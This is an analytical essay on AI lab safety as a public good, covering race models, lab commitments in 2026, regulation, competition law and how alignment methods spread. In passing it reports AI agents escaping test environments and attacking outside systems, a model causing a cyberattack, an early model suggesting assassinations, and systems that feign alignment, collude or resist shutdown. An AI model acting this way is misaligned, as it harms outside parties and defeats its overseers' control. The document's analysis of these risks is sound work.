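One company's failure can also bring regulation or public distrust on the whole industry. Any lab can cause a scandal, so the chance that one happens follows the product rule. How harshly governments then react may depend on the worst conduct they have seen, which is closer to the minimum. A careful lab may escape this kind of harm by opening its records to inspectors to set itself apart from the lab at fault. Strict rules may also help it if they cost its rivals more.

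### One risky lab and two careful ones

Suppose one lab has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and two others have a 1 per cent chance each. If the labs' risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 88.2 per cent, which leaves a joint risk of 11.8 per cent. Under the minimum rule, the joint risk would be the worst lab's 10 per cent.

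| | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of 10%, 1% and 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| The risky lab halves its risk | 5% | 6.9% |
| The two careful labs remove all their risk | 10% | 10% |
| The two careful labs relax to 10% each | 10% | 27.1% |

The two rules have almost the same implications for where a regulator should act first. Halving the worst lab's risk removes about 5 percentage points under either rule, while eliminating all risk at both careful labs removes at most 1.8. The worst lab deserves attention because it has so much more risk to remove, and its first improvements are probably easy. Under the product rule, removing one percentage point of risk there lowers the joint risk by 0.98 points, only slightly more than the 0.89 points from doing the same at a careful lab.

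The last row of the table matters more for the careful labs. If they relaxed until they were as risky as the worst lab, the joint risk would more than double under the product rule, though it would not change under the minimum rule. A lab's care may therefore be pointless against theft while other labs are careless, but it still reduces the risk from independent accidents.

### What a lab gains by cutting safety

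In Hirshleifer's model, a contributor that does less gains only the effort it saves, but a lab that does less may also pull ahead of its rivals. To add this to the standard example, suppose each of the five contributors gains 4 for every unit its contribution is below the average of the others' and loses 4 for every unit above it. These gains and losses add up to zero across the five contributors, so the efficient level under the weakest-link rule is still 6.

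At a common level of 6, cutting back a little saves a contributor 6 per unit and wins it another 4 from its rivals, but costs it only 6 in lost protection. It cuts back until

12 − x = x + 4

which is at 4. The equilibria are now the common levels from 0 to 4, and each contributor nets at most 32 instead of 36. If the competitive gain were 12 per unit or more, nobody would contribute at all.

Better coordination would not solve this problem, because these five would break a promise to build to 6 even if they were certain the others would keep theirs. Owners on Anarchia would keep that promise if they trusted one another.

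*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition erodes safety when the value of finishing first tempts developers to take less care. Two models from 2026 also include a shared hazard, and they combine the labs' conduct in different ways.

### A race in which hazards add up

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster rival labs develop AI than they would under a common limit. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

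Going faster brings a lab's profits forward and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety research, which in the main version of the model makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. The total hazard is the sum of the labs' hazards, which is equivalent to multiplying their chances of avoiding disaster, as in the product rule.

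A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, π at one half and κ at 0.075, a month's delay has to reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points before a racing lab will accept it. If the labs chose one speed together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. Racing labs demand another 0.5 points because each counts only its own share of the loss, and another 7.5 because a slower lab is less likely to win the prize.

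| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common limit binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend 50 per cent, so the size of the competitive effect follows from the assumed speed.

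The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, but removing it when each lab already counts all the hazard that its own research adds closes only 39 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent, and the labs' neglect of one another's losses becomes the larger cause, averaged over the two orders.

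If one lab alone adopts the common limit, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the limit would bring if it bound all three labs. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab's own lower hazard, since the risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if its rivals did not slow down. If only the most reckless lab mattered, restraint by one lab would achieve nothing until the others followed. The restrained lab cannot count on its rivals slowing down too, because they react to a little restraint by speeding up when the prize is small relative to what each lab stands to keep anyway.

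Adding labs to the race raises the risk from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four or five, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the hazard. Gan finds that labs would slow down voluntarily if they all published every capability finding at once, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would also read what was published.

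The model assumes that safety knowledge accumulates with time. Without that assumption, even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down. Each lab also chooses one speed for the whole period and cannot react to what the others do. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes 50 per cent an equilibrium, because hurrying through the dangerous stage then reduces exposure so much.

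### A race in which only the leader matters

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use a rule closer to the minimum. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that depends only on how far that firm is past the threshold, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Restraint is a weakest-link good here because the firm that has held back least determines the danger to both.

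As on Anarchia, there can be more than one equilibrium. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow too. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, each firm gives up 0.5 if both slow, and a firm that slows alone gives up 1.

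Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce a racing firm's value by as much as the growing danger of an endless race does. Their main result for the example is as follows.

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and they cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but endless racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival raced on.

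Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the firms start tied at the threshold. Each firm's expected profits are then about 16 per cent higher if both pace than if both race, but a firm that slows down alone is worse off. Firms that only maximise profits can therefore stay in the worse equilibrium, where both race, just as owners on Anarchia can stay behind low dykes.

Pacing is harder if a firm can hide its progress. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a lab that breaks an agreement may build a lead before its rival notices. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, pacing lasts only if the delay before discovery is less than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, where the firms have less to fear from racing, the limit is about a seventh as long. This supports the case for embedded evaluators,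 outsiders who work inside a lab and can see its unreleased models.

A larger danger makes restraint easier in this model, but Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it deters nobody. In Tan's race, the loser gets almost nothing and suffers along with everyone else if the winner causes a catastrophe. A player who expects the rival to go ahead faces the same ruin whether he waits or not, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect his decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger. Tan's players resemble an owner on Anarchia who is sure that his neighbour will build nothing. Tan describes the bottom equilibrium of a weakest-link good well, but assumes that the players are already in it.

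The more optimistic model also conveniently assumes that there are only two firms and that safety advances at a steady rate without either of them paying for it.

### What the labs did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered this the company's most serious case of unexpected behaviour (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Anthropic has also reported that its agents escaped test environments and attacked outside systems (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Such accidents can be explained without a theory of matching. Accidents at two labs fit the product rule, in which any lab can be the source of harm,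 though both labs may have had the same weakness in how they test agents.

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The investigation shows that regulators may treat the labs as a group, but it doesn't show that one lab's lapse makes them do so.

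Anthropic's change of policy in February fits matching better. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A lab that thinks the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead has little reason to stop while others continue. But a lab that only feared losing customers would have made the same change. If accidents follow the product rule, a pause by Anthropic alone would still have removed some of the risk.

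The new condition partly resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the firm behind races and the leader may wait for it. But in their strategy, tied firms also hold back unless they are already too far above the safety threshold. If every lab paused only when it had a significant lead, tied labs would all continue.

In September the labs appeared to raise their safety commitments to match each other. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such a pledge is less of a burden when a rival makes it too, because neither lab then bears the delay or the scrutiny alone.

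OpenAI has so far delivered less than a full match. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord is therefore another possible explanation for the agreements, as is pressure on OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

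Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits the theory. An assessor who sees a model only shortly before release does little to shorten the time a lab can race unnoticed.

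Relations between OpenAI's staff and its outside evaluators have also been tense. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

Anthropic has given deep access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found, with wide uncertainty, that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

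If safety research has not sped up as well, restraint has become harder to sustain, because each firm has more growth to lose by holding back. In the two-firm example with a constant hazard above the threshold, doubling full speed while safety advances at its old pace raises the hazard needed for joint pacing from 0.5 to 1.5.

### Minimum standards for labs

A minimum standard works better against theft than against accidents, because it raises security at the labs thieves would target. It also removes the worst accident risks, but it gives labs that already exceed it no reason to do more, even though their extra care would still make everybody safer.

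On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary and has no penalties. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that when reporters asked President Trump whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding. Such an agreement could be enough on Anarchia, where owners want to build as high as their neighbours, but it is weaker among labs that could gain by doing less than they promised.

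The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's model, if all three labs have to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 but remain free to race, they raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. If a common speed limit also applied, the risk would be about 4 per cent. The racing figure is extreme, because it leaves no computing power for customers, whose payments the model ignores. But a lab that feels safer may plausibly give up some of the extra safety to go faster. A speed limit agreed between companies might break competition law, so a government would probably have to set it.

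The European Union's AI Act does have legal force. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The security requirement addresses theft, the case in which a minimum standard works best. But a thief can target a lab that does not sell in Europe, and a lab that expects to win a large enough prize may risk a fine. Like the accord, the Act does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

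A badly placed standard can do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Suppose they earn 20 per unit of safety and split it equally, and each pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 5 units, so the product has a safety level of 10 and each firm nets 75.

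If a regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 9, the developer can choose to add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then adds all 9 units and nets only 9, while the developer nets 90. Safety falls from 10 to 9 because the developer stops contributing once the rule guarantees that level. If the regulator instead requires 10 units from the developer and 20 in the finished product, each firm adds 10 units and nets 100. Neither would add that much without the requirements, since each receives only half the revenue from its own effort.

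Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this backfiring effect in a model where several specialist firms compete and negotiate fees with the developer. One reason may be that Tsoy's developer invests in safety before negotiating, so a less safe model can earn it lower fees, whereas Laufer and colleagues have the firms divide the revenue first. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the developer or the specialists, though strict ones reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

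Both models describe a supply chain, not a race between labs, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. They are most useful for deciding whether to regulate the lab that builds an AI model or the companies that use it. A weak standard for those companies alone is the riskier choice, since the lab may respond by leaving the safety work to them.

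## One AI lab's breakthrough: how far safety research is a best-shot good

A lab that leaves safety work to others may be hoping that one of them will discover a better method. Once a lab publishes such a method, every other lab can use it without using it up, and nobody gains if a second lab repeats the discovery. Only the best method then seems to matter, which is the argument for calling safety research a best-shot good. If that is right, one lab should end up funding the research while the rest free ride, as other countries do when one country builds the asteroid defence.

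If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is protected, whatever the others have done, but a safety method reduces the danger only from the labs that use it.

### Two attempts at classification

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's categories to the problem of ensuring that AI far beyond human abilities is safe and benefits everyone. It classed the technical work, such as giving a system the right values and keeping it under control, as a "single best effort", like asteroid defence. It classed preventing one country from grabbing the benefits as mutual restraint, like a ban on nuclear tests.

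The essay makes the best-shot claim only for the technical problems "in isolation". It assumes that governments lead development, and predicts a serious attempt at these problems only if those governments are not racing each other. A country that fears that a rival will seize the benefits has reason to hurry, and may then skip a safety method that somebody else has already discovered.

In a larger, Oxford-led study, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues divide the subject more finely. They treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate-effort problem. They treat basic safety and monitoring, wherever people develop or use AI, as a weakest-link problem. They class only breakthroughs as best-shot goods, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended. For breakthroughs, they suggest concentrating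 resources on a few key problems, provided that everyone can use the solutions.

They also suggest that powerful states may form a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for those who gain enough from a good to provide it whatever others do. All five countries in the asteroid example were in this position. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that with AI, powerful states acting separately may intensify the race and so lose some of the benefit of their safety work.

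A further difficulty is the "safety-capability paradox". Research into a model's inner workings may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful and riskier one. Some safety work avoids this problem, including incident response plans, tools that detect harmful content, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work, such as making systems more reliable, almost inevitably improves their performance. A state that fears its rivals can share an incident response plan at little risk, but it may keep a reliability technique secret because sharing it would improve the rivals' systems too.

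### What a discovery is worth

Suppose three labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One of them discovers a method that cuts the risk to 1 per cent at any lab that uses it.

| Labs using the method | Joint risk | Risk if only the worst lab matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 5% |
| One | 10.7% | 5% |
| Two | 6.9% | 5% |
| All three | 3.0% | 1% |

The discoverer's own use of the method accounts for only about a third of the possible reduction in joint risk. The third lab to adopt it lowers the joint risk by 3.9 percentage points, slightly more than the first does, because the other labs are by then less likely to fail. If the danger depended only on the worst lab, as it may with theft, the method would not reduce the risk until every lab had adopted it.

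A less effective method can therefore protect people more if it works at more labs. A perfect method that works at only one lab would leave a joint risk of 9.8 per cent, while a mediocre one that cuts the risk to 3 per cent at each of the three labs would leave 8.7 per cent. Under a pure best-shot rule, the perfect method would protect people more.

A safety finding has its full effect only after somebody discovers it, discloses it, makes it work on other labs' systems, and persuades those labs to adopt it. The best-shot rule fits discovery fairly well but fits the later steps badly.

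### Discovery and disclosure

Even at the first step, safety research fits the best-shot model imperfectly, because labs may not know which method is best. When several batteries fire at a missile, anyone can see whether one of them hit it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that developers can usually tell quickly, from customers and standard tests, whether a system has become more useful. A fall in the risk of a rare disaster is much harder to observe.

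Methods also build on one another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. In 2022 Anthropic published a variant, RLAIF, in which an AI system provides much of the feedback by following principles written by people. RLHF was still valuable after RLAIF appeared, so discovery is closer to a better-shot good, in which lesser contributions also have some value.

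Disclosure can serve a lab's own interests. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the three labs 100, and the method costs nothing to use. If only the discoverer uses it, the joint risk falls by 3.6 percentage points, which is worth 3.6 to the discoverer. If all three labs use it, the discoverer gains 11.3. A lab that considered only the common hazard would therefore publish the method and be 7.7 better off. The discoverer would keep it secret only if secrecy earned more than 7.7, as it might if the method also improved the lab's products. This commercial reason for secrecy is strongest for the entangled work that Blomquist and colleagues describe.

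Labs have published important methods besides RLAIF. OpenAI researchers published AI debate in 2018, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In 2025 Google DeepMind described the range of safety techniques it intended to rely on. But outsiders can count only what labs publish, so they cannot tell from this record how much labs hold back.

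Secrecy can have a safety reason too. Guest and colleagues suggest that when a finding could also speed up dangerous capabilities, its discoverers might share it only with people who work on safeguards. They acknowledge that fewer researchers could then check the finding or build on it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found few public details of how the agreement works.

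An arrangement of this kind restricts a public good to its members. That is reasonable when outsiders could misuse the information, but it is a poor way to share a method for preventing accidents, because a lab outside the group can cause a catastrophe that harms the members.

### Making the method work elsewhere

A published method may still be of little use to another lab. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Most leading models learn their abilities from a large body of data and then get further training that shapes their behaviour. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fit easily into that second stage.

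Other techniques fit the best-shot model less well. Debate assumes that a system learns its skills and its good behaviour together. So does iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own, would need a new kind of training from the start, so a lab that had read everything its inventors had written could still be years from using it.

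Even a compatible technique may need work at every lab. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Another lab can copy the procedure, but it has to find the patterns in its own models.

Safety tests seem to transfer between labs more easily than training methods. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Felstead notes that each company tested only models the other had already released. The exercise could reveal weaknesses that a developer had missed, but it came too late to fix them before the models were released and could cause harm.

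### The cost to the adopter

Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. They expect the tax to be high for Scientist AI, because systems trained that way would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future. They are unsure how high it would be for debate, which needs long exchanges between several AI systems and ultimately a human judge, though less demanding versions may be possible.

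In the example with three labs, suppose using the method now costs each lab 5. A lab that adopts it lowers the joint risk by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on how many others have adopted it, so it always gains less than 5. As a result, no lab adopts the method, although each would be 6.3 better off if all three did.

This is ordinary free riding, and it happens after the discovery is complete and free to everyone. A small payment from the other two labs could persuade the last lab to adopt. Adoption is worth 3.9 to the last lab, 1.1 less than it costs, and 7.8 to the other two combined, so they could easily cover the shortfall. Competition makes the problem harder, because a lab that accepts slower or less capable products may also lose customers to its rivals.

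The labs may not know which methods their rivals have adopted. Dung and Mai note that the public does not know whether the OpenAI models in one well-known safety experiment had gone through RLAIF. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether the last lab has adopted a method, and neither can a rival that would adopt it only if the others did.

### A method that sold products

The safety tax disappears if a method also makes products better, and RLHF spread for this reason. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the approach in 2017. Anthropic was using it by 2022 to make models more likely to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI used it on GPT-4. By 2025, according to Dung and Mai, it was a standard part of training for many language models. They explain that it is only moderately expensive, can be added to other training, and prevents behaviour that companies want to avoid anyway,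 such as insulting users.

Guest and colleagues stress that RLHF both reduced risks and made systems more useful. It helped models turn down dangerous requests and also summarise text. A more useful chatbot brings in more money, so a lab could adopt RLHF without caring about anyone else's safety.

But a lab can adopt the profitable part of such a method without the protective part. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it harmless. A tester who posed to the earlier version as a radical who wanted to slow AI down reported that it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but the example shows that we can tell little about how safe a lab's models are from the fact that it uses RLHF.

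Wide adoption can also increase the danger. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release is worth 3 to the developer and 3 to its customers, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the developer and 1,000 for other people. At a risk of 5 per cent, the developer's expected loss is 5, which is more than its gain of 3, so it doesn't release the system. If a new method cuts the risk to 1 per cent, the developer's expected loss falls to 1 and it releases the system. The total expected harm is then 11 and the total benefit is only 6, so people would have been better off if nobody had discovered the method.

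Higher profits may have a similar effect over a longer period. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, which gave OpenAI more money to train its next, more powerful system. The method was not a mistake, since models without it would have been worse in many ways. But how widely a safety method is used is not a reliable measure of how much safety it has brought.

### Who pays for research

If using the method costs nothing, its discovery is worth 11.3 to each of the three labs, or 33.9 in total. Any one lab would pay for research that cost 10 if it thought nobody else would, but each would rather another lab paid. No lab would pay alone for research that cost 20, even though the three together would gain far more than that.

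Shared funds are one way round this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum support independent research through its AI Safety Fund. Governments and charitable foundations can also pay, and Guest and colleagues advise them to choose work that reduces large risks but does little to make products more useful. Companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it may only replace theirs, just as a poor country may cut its own spending when a rich one provides help in kind.

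Their examples of neglected work include training systems not to seek unnecessary power, detecting when a system starts behaving in a new way, and deliberately producing small cases of dangerous behaviour to study. They do not want public funders to support only these areas, because experts disagree about which work has the best ratio of safety to usefulness, and others may already have funded the best projects.

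Dung and Mai make a related case for public programmes to develop techniques with a high safety tax, such as Scientist AI, because private labs would fear falling behind if they developed them. Public money would solve the problem of discovering these techniques, but labs would still have to adopt them, much as eradicating smallpox took far more than a vaccine. A lab that would not pay to develop a less capable system may not use one developed by a government, so a funder may also have to pay labs to use it or persuade governments to require it.

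Requiring companies to give away what they discover would not necessarily help. Blomquist and colleagues warn that firms may invest less in safety research if they must pay for it and share the results. This warning matters most for methods with commercial value. If a method only reduces the common hazard, the company that discovers it benefits when rivals use it too.

### What competition law allows

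Competition law could in principle prevent labs from working together. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they would permit. Felstead explains that when competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, US courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors case by case, according to whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

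Sharing a safety technique or an incident report normally falls under the case-by-case test. An agreement to stop development whenever a model proves dangerous might not, because it restricts output. Felstead considers a pause legally fairly safe if one lab acts alone, and entirely safe if the law requires it. If the labs promised an independent auditor that they would all pause when any of them failed a safety test, a court might weigh the benefits, but the labs could not count on that.

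In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need one and that the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. The article also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let labs share information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats.

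Officials have been sceptical of antitrust exemptions but fairly unconcerned about technical cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The article also cites a 2014 statement by the US agencies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. According to the article, cooperation on technical standards, conditions for release and the pace of development would probably be more difficult.

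Adoption falls into this difficult area. If the three labs all agreed to use the costly method, each would gain 6.3. But if using it meant later releases or weaker products, a customer could call the agreement a restriction on competition. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the opinions of unnamed competition lawyers and economists. Most opposed an exemption and would welcome guidance from the agencies. One doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that such bidding endangered the public.

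Private lawsuits add to the risk. On 18 September, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement to slow development. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the subscribers accept that AI may pose safety risks. Their complaint concerns the pace of development, not shared research.

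Guidance from the agencies would not stop such lawsuits, and it may not last. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. In July 2026, the Justice Department revived a scheme that lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued under the scheme in 1987, according to *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026). Existing statutes only partially protect agreements to slow down, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

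Competition law therefore seems a small obstacle to telling rivals about a discovery but a larger one to agreeing with them that everyone will bear the cost of using it.

### Whether to back several programmes

When nobody knows which idea will work, as in the search for a cure, it is worth funding several attempts. This is an objection to the best-shot view, under which a second programme is wasteful. The objection is stronger when the programmes can succeed or fail independently.

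Dung and Mai list seven conditions that might make a safety technique fail, such as a sudden jump in a system's abilities, or a system that pretends to share its developers' aims. In their analysis, RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between AI systems. If three labs each perfected a different one of these techniques, the result would be closer to one attempt than to three, because the same conditions could defeat them all. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly uncertain, but the three techniques have enough in common to make the overlap plausible.

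A weaker technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the current method fails 10 per cent of the time. One new technique fails 5 per cent of the time, but always in cases where the current method fails too. Another fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the current method. Adding the first leaves a 5 per cent chance that both methods fail, while adding the second leaves a 2 per cent chance.

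Dung and Mai identify debate and representation engineering as such a pair. Debate may expose a system that is pretending, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Both could still fail if a system behaved well in training and differently elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

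### One method at every lab

If every lab adopts the best method, a flaw in it could make them all fail at once. When a failure at any lab harms everyone, this is only a partial argument against relying on one breakthrough.

Suppose three labs each use two methods, every method fails 10 per cent of the time, and a lab causes a catastrophe only if both of its methods fail. The table gives the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe.

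| | Labs fail independently | Labs fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The two methods fail independently | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| The two methods fail together | 27.1% | 10.0% |

Catastrophe is less likely when the labs fail together, because there are fewer separate chances for one to happen. It is more likely when the methods within each lab share a weakness. In the table, risk is lowest when all the labs use the same two methods and those methods have different flaws.

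Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say they rely on several layers of protection. The layers help much less if they share weaknesses, and labs may choose layers that do because they are cheaper. In Dung and Mai's comparison, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap because they fit the usual way of training models, but this shared basis also makes them tend to fail in the same conditions. A lab that adopts whatever costs least may end up in the bottom row of the table.

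Failing together is worse than failing independently if the labs can contain one another's accidents. Suppose one lab's working system could stop the damage from the other two, so that a catastrophe happened only if all three failed. In the bottom row, the risk would then be 10 per cent if the labs fail together and 0.1 per cent if they fail independently. The case for having labs rely on different methods therefore depends on whether one lab's working system could stop the damage from another's failed one, and so far nobody has shown that it could.
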